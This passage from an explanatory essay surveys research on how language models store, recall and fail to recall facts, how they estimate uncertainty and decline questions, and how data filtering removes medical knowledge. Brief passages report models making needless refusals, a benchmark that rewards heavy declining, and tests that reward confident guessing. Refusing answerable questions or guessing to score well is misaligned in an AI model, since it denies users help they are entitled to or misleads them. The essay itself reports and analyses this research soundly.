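The two pairs have the same total, 2b + w1 + w2, and so the same average. Log loss plotted against the score is a curve that bends upwards, so a pair with a fixed average has the lowest loss when its two scores are equal. The best rule therefore gives all four rows the same score, and the best shared score is 0, a probability of one half. The loss is still 1 bit, and the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0.

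If we add the product x1·x2 as a third input, the score K·(2·x1 + 2·x2 − 4·x1·x2 − 1) comes to −K, K, K and −K on the four rows, which are all the right sign. At K = 5 the loss is about 0.01 bits, and it falls towards zero as K grows. The usable information is now 1 bit, while the Shannon information stays at 1 bit.

Logistic regression gets nothing from the two bits, even though B can score 75%, because it can't learn "or" without being most confident on the row it gets wrong. If it gives the right answer a probability of 75% on the first three rows, it must give the right answer on (1,1) a probability of only 1 in 28. Its average loss is then 1.5 bits, which is worse than ignoring the input. A class that divides the rows with a threshold, as B does, and gives each side its own fixed probability does better. With "or", it can be certain of 0 on (0,0) and give 1 a probability of two thirds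 on the other three rows, so it gets 0.31 bits from the input.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure that applies to single cases and can be negative. For the threshold class, the value is 1 bit for (0,0) and about −0.6 bits for (1,1). The second value is negative because the rule would have done better on that row without seeing the input.

### What processing can and can't add

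The data processing inequality, a theorem of Shannon's information theory, states that no computation on X can increase the information X carries about Y. A rule that takes X can match any rule that takes a processed input t(X) by computing t first. Processing therefore gains nothing when every rule is available, but it can help when the available rules are restricted and none of them can do this. For example, no logistic regression on two bits can multiply them, so multiplying them beforehand supplies a step that the class could not carry out.

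System A's one bit, x1, is independent of the answer, so its usable information is zero for every class, and no processing of x1 will change that.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encrypted messages. If an army intercepts its opponent's orders in a code that unlimited computation could break, the coded text carries as much Shannon information about the opponent's plans as the plain text. A program that reads ordinary language can predict almost nothing about those plans from the coded text, but a good deal from the decrypted text. Unlike Shannon information, usable information can also depend on which variable is used to predict the other. A limited computer can easily multiply two large primes but has difficulty recovering them from the product, so the primes give it a lot of usable information about the product, while the product gives it almost none about the primes.

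The measure describes the best rule in a class, as if someone could retrain the system for each new task. But people who use a language model have one fixed set of parameters and can change only the question.

### Biographies that a model can recite

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, which let them control all the training data. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. In the basic version, each person had one biography of six sentences, always in the same order. When continuing these biographies, the models got the first word or word fragment of each fact right more than 99% of the time.

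Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people, such as where someone was born, and tested them on the other half. The models got only 9.7% of these questions right. Most of their correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name in the text. A model with 682 million parameters, nearly 7,000 for each person, also failed after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

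Accuracy on the same test rose to 96.6% when the training text included five biographies of each person, with different wording and sentence order. Five rewordings with the sentences in a fixed order gave 41%, and five shuffles of identical sentences gave 70%.

To see where the facts were, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read them from the network's internal activity at different points in a biography. In models that had seen one biography per person, a classifier identified the employer about 2% of the time until the words just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to almost 100%. In models trained on five varied biographies per person, it identified the employer almost every time as soon as the person's name had appeared.

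The first kind of model had linked the employer to everything that came before it in the text. It had stored, roughly, that someone born on that date in Princeton, who studied communications at MIT, works at Meta. The model would produce the employer if prompted with the earlier sentences, but a question contains only the name.

Timing also mattered. When the training text included questions about half the people from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. Giving some people varied biographies also improved answers about people who had only one, so variety seems to change how a model stores facts in general. These experiments used small models and invented people, whereas real facts that are at all well known appear on the web in many wordings. The results show that a model can hold a fact without being able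 to answer a question about it, but not how often this happens in commercial models.

### Why facts run one way

System D is modelled on a failure that Berglund and colleagues named the "reversal curse", and they sketch an explanation for it. When a model trains on "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space", training adjusts the parameters to make the description more probable after the name. The model never has to produce the name from the description, so training doesn't make the name more probable after the description.

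"The Reversal Curse" reports failed attempts to get models to recall facts in the opposite order from training. Adding other facts in both orders to the training data, so that the model could pick up the pattern, did not help, and neither did enlarging the dataset from 3,000 to 40,000 examples in another run. The order mattered for instructions too. Llama models trained on instructions of the form "answer this question with this answer" followed them more than 80% of the time, but less than 7% of the time when the instruction put the answer before the question.

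If the explanation is right, a model that has to predict in both directions should do better. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which is trained to fill in gaps in text, got about 80% of reversed questions right, while Llama, which predicts only the next word, got none right. A different way of fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 points. Learning to fill in gaps does not always help, though. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models like BERT, which also learn by restoring hidden words, could not answer their biography questions unless the answer was a single word or a few independent words.

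For real facts the evidence is less direct, because outsiders don't know what text a commercial model was trained on. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name the parents of 1,000 celebrities 79% of the time, but when given those parents, it could name the child only 33% of the time. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. GPT-4's training may have made it reluctant to discuss private individuals, but Llama models without such training had the same gap. The likely cause is that people rarely write about a celebrity's mother except in text about the celebrity. Golovneva and colleagues argue that even training on trillions of words won't remove the problem, since most names are rare and many facts about them will appear in only one order.

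### Encoded and recalled

When a commercial model answers wrongly, its developers may not know whether it never stored the fact or can't reach it. Calderon and colleagues tried to distinguish the two from behaviour alone, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. One fact is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Each fact goes through two tests:

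- **Encoded:** the model receives the opening of the Wikipedia page up to the point where Paterson's name would come. It either continues the text or answers a question about the bassist. One success out of these two tasks is enough.
- **Known:** without the page, the model answers four questions. Two ask for the bassist in different wordings, and two ask which band Paterson formed with the others. It has to succeed on all four.

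Calderon and colleagues sampled eight answers to every question and counted a success if more than half of the gradable answers were right. In the encoding test, the models had to answer immediately, so that they could not work out a fact they hadn't stored. The researchers ran the knowledge test both with and without "thinking", which means writing out intermediate steps before the answer. They used the results to sort each fact into one of five profiles, shown here for four of the models as percentages of facts.

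| Profile | Encoded | Known | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | no | no | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Recall failure | yes | no | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Direct recall | yes | without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

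The two Gemma models differ mainly in size, with 27 billion and 1 billion parameters. The larger one stores far more of the facts, but it also has more stored facts that it can't recall. The strongest models tested had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% without thinking.

Rare facts were harder to recall. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least visited.

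In the models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but did not know directly. The reason is not obvious, since recalling a bassist's name doesn't require reasoning. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly helps the model find what it has stored, much as people retrieve a name by thinking about where they heard it. They considered two other explanations. Thinking might make answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right, but these models also gave the right answer more consistently after thinking. Thinking might let the model derive the fact from others, but it recovered at most a fifth of the facts the model had not encoded.

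### Storage or a good guess

The test for encoding gives the model about a hundred words of the original page, so a model might complete the sentence without having stored the fact. To guard against this, Calderon and colleagues had a language model choose the facts and told it to reject any that a reader could guess. In their instructions, they give "Airlink is based in Johannesburg, South Africa" as a bad choice because anyone can supply the country. But they also list "tennis player" as an excellent choice in a sentence that begins by calling Liam Broady a British professional, and a model that had never heard of him could well guess that. The model choosing the facts probably knew most of the answers, which makes it hard to judge how guessable they were.

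The smallest Gemma model passed the test for only 14% of facts, so the page alone isn't enough to work out most answers. Larger models guess better, however, which may explain some of the rise in encoding with model size. The finding that thinking helps mainly with encoded facts doesn't rule this out, because a fact that is easy to guess from the page may also be easier to reason out without it. A better test would use pages about events that happened after a model's training ended, because the model could pass only by guessing.

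The scoring also favours encoding. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as known only if it passes all four. Suppose a model passes each question with a probability of 90%, independently of the others and whether or not it sees the page. It would pass at least one of two questions 99% of the time and all four only 66% of the time, which is close to the results for the strongest models. Answers to questions about the same fact are not independent, so this example exaggerates the effect, but some of the gap between encoding and recall must come from the scoring, though users would still notice the failures.

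Calderon and colleagues also infer that the models had stored the link between two names in both directions and merely failed to recall it in one. Their evidence doesn't quite support this. When the models could choose from four options, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. But a model that can see the options can test each of them forwards. If it is asked for the band whose bassist is Paterson and "Love and Money" is on the list, it only needs to recall that band's bassist and check that he is Paterson. A fact stored in one direction is enough for this, so the result is compatible with the finding by Coda-Forno and colleagues that models store a fact and its reverse as separate entries.

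The other main result, about encoding, is limited because the facts come from Wikipedia. Developers are likely to include Wikipedia in training text, and many other sites copy or paraphrase it, so its facts probably appear there several times. Even the least visited pages in the sample cover subjects that somebody thought worth an article. The selection also removed facts that change over time and questions with more than one good answer. The encoding rate of 95 to 98% for the remaining facts is therefore weak evidence of how much a model has stored from company manuals, local newspapers or specialist journals, where encoding failures could be far more common. Calderon and colleagues warn that the results may not extend beyond Wikipedia.

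### Errors despite knowing

A model can recall a fact under one prompt and fail to recall it under another that is almost the same. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, measured this in three models that were small even for 2024, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. "Hallucination" is the usual term for a false statement by a language model. They asked each model a trivia question six times under a neutral prompt. If the right answer never came up, they classed the model as lacking the knowledge. If it came up all six times, they classed the question as high-knowledge. They set aside the rest, then asked the high-knowledge questions again with something added to the prompt.

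| Addition to the prompt | Wrong answers in high-knowledge cases |
|---|---|
| An instruction to be factual and precise | 4–12% |
| A request for answers in the voice of an invented character | 4–13% |
| A story with spelling mistakes, in which Bob only needs to pass a test | 4–14% |
| Three wrong answers to other questions | 11–24% |

Gemma-2-9B correctly gave "pentahedron" as the name for a solid with five flat faces, but answered "pentagon" after being instructed to be truthful.

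Simhi and colleagues next put a corrective instruction in front of the prompts that had produced errors, telling the model to be entirely factual and precise regardless of any issues in the text. This fixed 9 to 51% of the errors the model made despite knowing the answer, depending on the model, the questions and the earlier addition, but only 1 to 3% of the errors where the model lacked the knowledge. This suggests looking up the answer when the model lacks it and trying a different prompt when the model has it.

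The contrast is real, but it comes partly from how the questions were selected. A model that fails a question six times out of six will very probably fail it again, and a model that gets it right all six times will very probably get it right under almost any new prompt. The content of the correction seems to matter little, since Simhi and colleagues found that other wordings worked about as well. The instruction that repaired errors is also almost the same as the one that had caused some of them, as both tell the model to be factual and precise. This suggests that the models' answers to these questions were unstable enough for small changes in wording to make them right or wrong, and it fits less well with the idea that the instruction made the models more careful. Even so, at least half of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer remained after the correction in nearly every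 condition, so prompting is a weak remedy for these errors too.

### When the answer is on the page

A language model can also fail to use information in its context. Many products search a collection of documents and put the passages they find into the context along with the user's question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A wrong answer from such a product may mean that the search missed the relevant passage, or that the model had the passage and misused it.

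*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these cases by defining a question as having sufficient context if some answer is plausible given that context. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so people can apply it without knowing the right answer, and a document that contains a mistake can still be sufficient.

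People labelled 115 difficult questions with their contexts by this definition, and Joren and colleagues put them to several models of the time.

| Model | Context | Correct | Declined to answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | sufficient | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| | insufficient | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | sufficient | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% |
| | insufficient | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
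| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | sufficient | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% |
| | insufficient | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 27B | sufficient | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% |
| | insufficient | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Even when given the necessary text, the three strongest models failed to answer about one question in six correctly. Better search would not have prevented these failures. Only 63 of the questions had sufficient context, so a single answer changes a figure in those rows by 1.6 points, and the small differences between the models mean little.

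Joren and colleagues also used a language model to label three larger sets of questions, after checking that it agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. In their summary, they report that the strongest models answered correctly 35 to 62% of the time on these sets without sufficient context. Some questions were easy to guess, such as yes-or-no questions. In other cases the model had stored the answer in training, or the context supplied one step and the model's parameters supplied the next. Insufficient context therefore shows only that the answer isn't in the documents, and a wrong answer may still come from the model failing to recall something it had stored.

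Some wrong answers despite sufficient context were not the model's failure, because the model had followed documents that contradicted the official answer. In other cases the context contained all the necessary information but the model did not combine it, for example when a question needed arithmetic or a chain of facts from different passages. This is similar to stating a rule correctly and then misapplying it. Joren and colleagues could not determine the cause of a substantial number of the errors.

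## Whether a system can tell that it does not know

The language models that Joren and colleagues tested declined only 50 to 62% of the questions whose context was insufficient. Declining all of them would not have made the models better informed, but users would have known to look elsewhere. To decline the right questions, a system needs a signal that separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. The most obvious signal is the probability it assigns to its answer, but equal probabilities can rest on very different amounts of evidence.

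### Two coins at 0.5

One person has a coin that she has never tossed. Another has tossed his coin 1,000 times and counted 500 heads. Both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss.

The difference appears if we treat p, a coin's long-run share of heads, as unknown. Assume a uniform prior, which means that before the first toss every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After h heads and t tails, Bayes' rule gives a distribution for p with mean (h + 1)/(h + t + 2) and variance

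(h + 1)(t + 1) / [(h + t + 2)²(h + t + 3)]

The forecast is the mean, which is 0.5 for both coins. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is about 0.29 for the untossed coin and about 0.016 for the other. If the next toss lands heads, the forecast rises to 0.67 for the untossed coin but only to 0.5005 for the other.

Statisticians call the uncertainty that comes from chance in the process itself aleatoric, after the Latin word for dice. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data would reduce. Uncertainty can be almost entirely aleatoric or a mixture of the two.

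The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what a system can observe. System A's uncertainty about the two-bit answer is aleatoric only until someone records x2.

### Measuring the two parts

Entropy measures the uncertainty of a forecast in bits. It is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 0 for certainty. Let y be the next outcome, D the data so far, and θ the unknown rule that produces the outcomes, which for a coin is just p. The entropy of the forecast then splits into two parts:

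H(y | D) = E[H(y | θ)] + I(y; θ | D)

The first term on the right is the expected entropy, the uncertainty that would remain, on average, for someone who knew the true rule, so it measures aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the mutual information between the outcome and the rule, which measures epistemic uncertainty.

| Coin | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
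| Never tossed | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 500 heads in 1,000 | 1 bit | 0.9993 bits | 0.0007 bits |

The untossed coin has the lower expected entropy because it may well be loaded, and a loaded coin is easier to predict for someone who knows how it is loaded.

A neural network has too many possible parameter settings for an exact average over rules. Engineers approximate one with an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. The entropy of the averaged forecast estimates the total uncertainty, and the average of the networks' own entropies estimates the aleatoric part. Suppose one network gives an answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. The average is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's own entropy is only 0.47 bits, so the epistemic part is 0.53 bits. If both networks had given 0.5, the epistemic part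 would be zero, because an ensemble detects ignorance through disagreement among its networks.

### Confident where the concept is missing

This measure suits cases like System C, whose data lack the row (1,1) and so fit both "or" and XOR. If we give the two rules equal weight, the forecast for (1,1) is 0.5. Each rule gives a definite answer, so the whole bit of uncertainty is epistemic. A real ensemble may not show this uncertainty, though. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, all five networks got the withheld combination wrong every time, so an ensemble of the five would have agreed on the wrong answer.

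A missing concept is worse, because building the ensemble more carefully will not help. Suppose an engineer trains many logistic regressions on the first three rows of the XOR table. As the calculation of usable information showed, a model of this kind that gets those rows right is most confident on (1,1), where it is wrong. If it gives the right answer a probability of 99% on each of the three rows, it gives the wrong answer on (1,1) odds of about 970,000 to 1. Every model in the ensemble will do the same, so total entropy and disagreement will both be close to zero on (1,1), the one row where the concept matters.

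Adding the fourth row to the data removes the false confidence but not the mistake. Every network then predicts 0.5 for all four rows. Total entropy is 1 bit and the networks agree, so the measure classes all the uncertainty as aleatoric, or due to chance, even though XOR is deterministic. The formula averages only over rules in the hypothesis class, so when the true rule is outside that class, the formula's split between chance and ignorance can be completely wrong.

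Networks have a related fault, in that they are often overconfident before they have learned anything. In a 2026 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a group at KAIST, a South Korean research university, first trained networks on random noise with random labels, which contain no pattern to learn, so the networks' confidence fell to chance level. After ordinary training, their confidence matched their accuracy more closely and was lower on unfamiliar inputs. This could plausibly help with missing examples, but it can't help the logistic regressions, whose confidence on (1,1) follows from their form.

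### Is all ignorance uncertainty?

Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) object to the whole approach in *Position*, arguing that machine learning treats ignorance as low confidence about variables that the system already represents. If the system's representation of its task leaves something out, its uncertainty estimates "assign calibrated confidence to an incomplete or misspecified task frame". A forecaster is calibrated if her probabilities match frequencies, so that it rains on 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain.

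In the drug trial without a severity column, the estimated recovery rate on the drug was 70%, but the true rate was 50%. With a hundred times as many patients, the standard deviation of that estimate would be about 0.6 percentage points, so the analyst would be more confident in a figure that is still wrong by 20 points.

Kaur and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ann Kerwin, who separated uncertainty from other kinds of ignorance such as error, taboo and denial. Some of these fit people better than machines, since a taboo requires a community to enforce it. Their work is a position paper on AI agents that act on their own initiative, and it reports no experiments. The paper's central claim holds for the entropy formula, as the XOR example shows. It holds less well for methods that look for unfamiliar inputs, although the image networks that Dietterich and Guyer studied mostly registered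 an absence of familiar features.

Attempts to detect unknown unknowns from behaviour have had little success so far. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models*, measured how much a model's answers varied across rewordings of a question. A classifier used this variation to sort 900 questions into known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. It was right 44.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A language model had made the supposed unknown unknowns by combining two fields, so the tested model may have been able to answer some of them.

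### Birthdays that appear once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation begins with the base model, which has been trained on a large collection of text but not yet trained further to be helpful. They consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that follow no pattern. A model can only guess the birthday of someone absent from its training text, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Its error rate therefore depends on how often it has to guess.

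Alan Turing found a way to estimate, from the training text alone, the chance that the next birthday record will describe a person new to the text. If one record is removed at random, the person it describes is new to the remaining text only if she had no other record. The share of records about people who appear once is therefore a good estimate of that chance. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may have stored the facts that appear once. Their share is used to estimate how often the model will be asked about facts it never saw, which are the source of the errors.

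The exact statement has some corrections. Let s be the share of once-only records, E the number of wrong answers to each question, N the number of records, and δ a measure of how badly calibrated the model is. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 20%, N is 100 million records and δ is zero, the floor on the error rate is about 18%. With a million records instead, it is under 8%, so the rule of thumb holds only with a lot of data. Kalai and colleagues also proved that some calibrated model can achieve an error rate of roughly s, so nobody could prove a much higher floor for this case.

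A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, and it avoids the floor on errors because its δ is large. The first stage of training rewards a model for predicting text, and people who write about birthdays usually state them, so a model that never stated one would predict badly. Kalai and colleagues show that this training pushes δ towards zero. Their result doesn't make false answers inevitable in finished products. A program that answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never invent anything.

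Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), for a setting without questions or the option of declining. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of that bound becomes empty when the training text is large compared with the number of statements it leaves unseen, without an added assumption about how probabilities are spread. All these results also assume that the facts are arbitrary, but many real facts can be partly worked out from others, and a model can do better on those.

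Kalai and colleagues derive another minimum error rate for models that lack a concept. Their example is an old type of language model that predicts each word from the two words before it. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both end in "out of", so the model can't distinguish them and will be wrong at least half the time if the two come up equally often. More training text won't help, just as more rows didn't help System B.

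### Tests that reward guessing

Developers could teach a model to decline to answer during the training that follows the first stage. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with a probability p of being right has an expected score of p. Declining scores zero, so guessing always pays. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a threshold t and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

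p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model that is 80% sure should decline. Several school examinations have used similar penalties.

The arithmetic is sound, but it describes an incentive, and how strongly developers respond to it is an empirical question. All developers face the same public tests, yet their models decline to answer at very different rates, so each company's training choices must also matter a good deal.

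### A familiar name

Some evidence of how a model decides to decline to answer comes from studying its internal workings. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how they affect one another.

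*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a group of features that is active by default and leads the model to reply that it lacks the information. When a question mentions a well-known person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a feature for known names suppresses this default. With an invented name, Michael Batkin, nothing suppresses it, and the model declines to answer. Artificially activating the "known answer" features during a question about Batkin made the model say, quite consistently, that he plays chess.

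The same thing can happen without any intervention. If the model recognises a name but has stored nothing else about the person, the known-name feature may still suppress the default, and the model then makes up an answer. The feature tracks how familiar the name is, which is only a rough guide to whether the model has the fact in question. If this account is right, the model should make up more answers about half-familiar people than about complete strangers, and a tester could check that without looking inside the model.

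The mechanism is only an example from one model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) calls such circuits "primitive" and says that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The method traces a simplified replacement for the network, so the strongest evidence is the chess experiment, in which the researchers altered the original model and its answer changed.

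### A signal that arrives too late

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the same decision in ten openly available models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of three collections. One has questions with no definite answer, one has questions about passages that may not contain the answer, and one has questions that need several documents, some with a necessary document removed. Just before the model produced its first word, they compared the highest score it gave any word that would begin an answer with the highest score it gave any word that would begin a refusal. In 97.6% of cases, the higher of the two scores correctly predicted whether the model would answer or refuse.

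On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model. Even so, a random answerable question had a higher margin than a random unanswerable one about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Nguyen and colleagues then identified the components of each network that influenced the margin most, typically about 5% of the total. Those in earlier layers built up a tendency to answer, and those in later layers pushed towards declining but were often too weak to reverse that tendency. This looks different from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where declining was the default, though the two groups used different methods and very different models. A small classifier that read the activity of the identified components made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own margin did, and it cut needless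 refusals by a factor of 2.5. So the networks held information about answerability that their output didn't use.

It is less clear whether the signal reflects what the model knows. Unanswerable questions often look odd regardless of what the reader knows. A person can tell that "Who will win the 2090 World Cup?" has no answer yet without recalling anything about football. A model could use such clues to separate many unanswerable questions from answerable ones, and this wouldn't show that it can recognise gaps in its own training.

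### Fourteen models at the edge of their knowledge

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, used questions that either have definite answers the model probably can't know or ask about things that don't exist. Their 3,000 questions fall into four equal groups: invented people, places and works; events after the model's training; very obscure true facts; and documents with the requested value replaced by a marker. They tested 14 models in August 2026, without search tools, conversation history or reasoning before the answer.

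A program classified each reply as declined or hedged, correct without qualification, or wrong without qualification. The models also stated a confidence from 0 to 100 for each answer. The calibration score below is 1 when this confidence matches how often the unqualified answers are right. The overall score weights restraint at 30%, avoidance of unqualified falsehoods at 45% and calibration at 25%.

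| Model | Declined or hedged | Right | Wrong | Calibration | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 73.7% | 10.3% | 16.0% | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86.1% | 2.7% | 11.1% | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57.4% | 10.3% | 32.3% | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 12.7% | 49.7% | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.0% | 8.9% | 63.1% | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.5% | 7.2% | 65.3% | 0.30 | 0.31 |

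These figures illustrate Kalai and colleagues' point about grading. On a test that counts only right answers, GPT-4o would score highest of the six models and Claude 4.5 Haiku lowest. If each wrong answer subtracted one point, the Claude models would lead the others by a wide margin, but a program that declined every question would outscore all six.

That last result also points to a weakness of the test, which favours models that decline a lot because two of its four groups contain no question that a model could answer correctly. Şenol and colleagues checked for blanket refusal only with the documents, by restoring the missing values. Across 3,624 pairs of questions, the models declined to answer 96.6% of the time when the value was missing and answered correctly 99.2% of the time when it was present. The visible marker probably helped too, as placeholders did in *AbsenceBench*, and a real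 company document with a missing figure has no such marker.

The program that sorted the replies also made mistakes. Two people independently labelled a sample of 560 replies, and they agreed closely with each other but much less with the program. On average, the program understated restraint by about 14 percentage points, and by less for the Claude models than for the others. The wrong-answer rates in the table are therefore probably too high, and the Claude models' lead too large. When Şenol and colleagues recalculated the overall score on that sample using the human labels, the four Claude models they had tested still came top, but in a different order.

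The scores on the four groups suggest that a model's ability to recognise a gap in a document differs from its ability to recognise a gap in its training data. Models that did well on invented entities also did well on recent events and obscure facts. Scores on the document questions had no detectable relation to scores on the other three groups, although a sample of 14 models could easily miss a moderate relation. Amazon's Nova Pro came first on documents and tenth on invented entities. Someone choosing a model to answer questions from company files should test directly whether it recognises when the files don't contain the answer.

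### The strongest models

Newer models did better than their predecessors in all four pairs that Şenol and colleagues could compare, by 0.05 on average. Four pairs are too few to show a general trend, and GPT-5.4-mini, which improved the most over its predecessor, GPT-4o mini, still ranked twelfth out of 14.

Several newer models are missing from the results. Google's newer Gemini models can't run without reasoning under the test's rules, and GPT-5.5 didn't return replies reliably enough. Reasoning and web search might change the results considerably, because a model that can search can look for information it lacks. But according to Nguyen and colleagues, large evaluations have found that even frontier models fail to decline reliably when a question has a false premise, lacks context or concerns an unknown future. Neither greater size nor longer reasoning reliably fixed this.

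### Which model am I?

Asking a model about its own name and abilities is a good test of self-knowledge. Variengien (2026, *LLMs don’t know who they are*) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which AI model they were, without the introductory text that normally identifies them. The models identified their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their version or their size within it.

It is unsurprising that a model doesn't know its own name, since most of its training text was written before the model existed. Recent models also underestimated their own abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own scores on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. When Variengien let models search the web and write code to test themselves, they barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes they did make came from finding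 out when their training data ended and inferring that they must be a later model.

Variengien suggests that models' beliefs about themselves come mainly from text about earlier models. Current models solved very hard tasks millions of times in training but seem to have no usable record of it. He describes the experiments as quick, so this explanation is a conjecture. If it is right, a model can underestimate its general ability and still overestimate how well it knows a particular fact, because the two judgements have different sources.

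Other researchers have tried to test self-knowledge by adding the pattern for some concept to a model's internal activity and asking the model whether it notices anything unusual. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reran such experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". Explanations that involve no introspection accounted for much of the apparent success. The most capable models are the most likely to have the ability, but only the companies that own them can run the experiment on them. Shiller says it is up to those companies to show that their models are different.

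## What a model loses when training data is removed

Developers sometimes want a language model not to know a subject, for example because the knowledge could help someone cause serious harm. One method is data filtering, which removes text about the subject before training. Nothing in the trained model marks what was removed, and the model will still answer questions about the subject. Its wrong answers may come from a missing fact or a missing concept, depending on how much text the filter removed and what the model can work out from the rest.

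### A model without medicine

Small research models have too little knowledge of dangerous subjects for filtering their training data to make a measurable difference. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore used medicine as a stand-in for those subjects. They tried to minimize the models' medical knowledge while preserving all other knowledge, including that of biology, which is closely related.

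They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. A classifier first decided which text was medical. It looked at the words on both sides, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford then compared three ways of filtering:

- **Document filtering** drops every page that the classifier judges to be medical.
- **Loss masking** works on tokens, the words and word fragments in which a model reads text. The model still reads the medical tokens, but training never adjusts its parameters to predict them.
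- **Token removal** also replaces each medical token with a marker, so the model never reads it.

If an article on indoor farming mentions food poisoning in passing, the token methods remove only that phrase, whereas a document filter has to drop or keep the whole article.

Rathi and Radford measured how well each filtered model predicted the text of medical papers, then estimated how much computing power would have been enough to train an unfiltered model to the same level. For the largest model, the estimate was less than a 7,000th of the power they had used with token removal, and about a 30th with document filtering. Filtering became more effective as the models grew.

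The ratio of 7,000 is rough and probably comes from extending the curve beyond the models these researchers trained. They enlarged the model and its training text together, which makes training compute grow roughly with the square of model size, so their smallest model would have used about 1/900 as much compute as their largest.

On questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored about as well as guessing. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores, but their scores in other subjects did not noticeably change. Exam scores can't fall much below guessing, so they barely distinguish a 30-fold slowdown from a 7,000-fold one. The difference was clearer on open questions. When a stronger model graded answers to health questions that people often search for online, the token-filtered models were about a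 tenth as likely as the unfiltered one to be correct, while document filtering lowered accuracy less.

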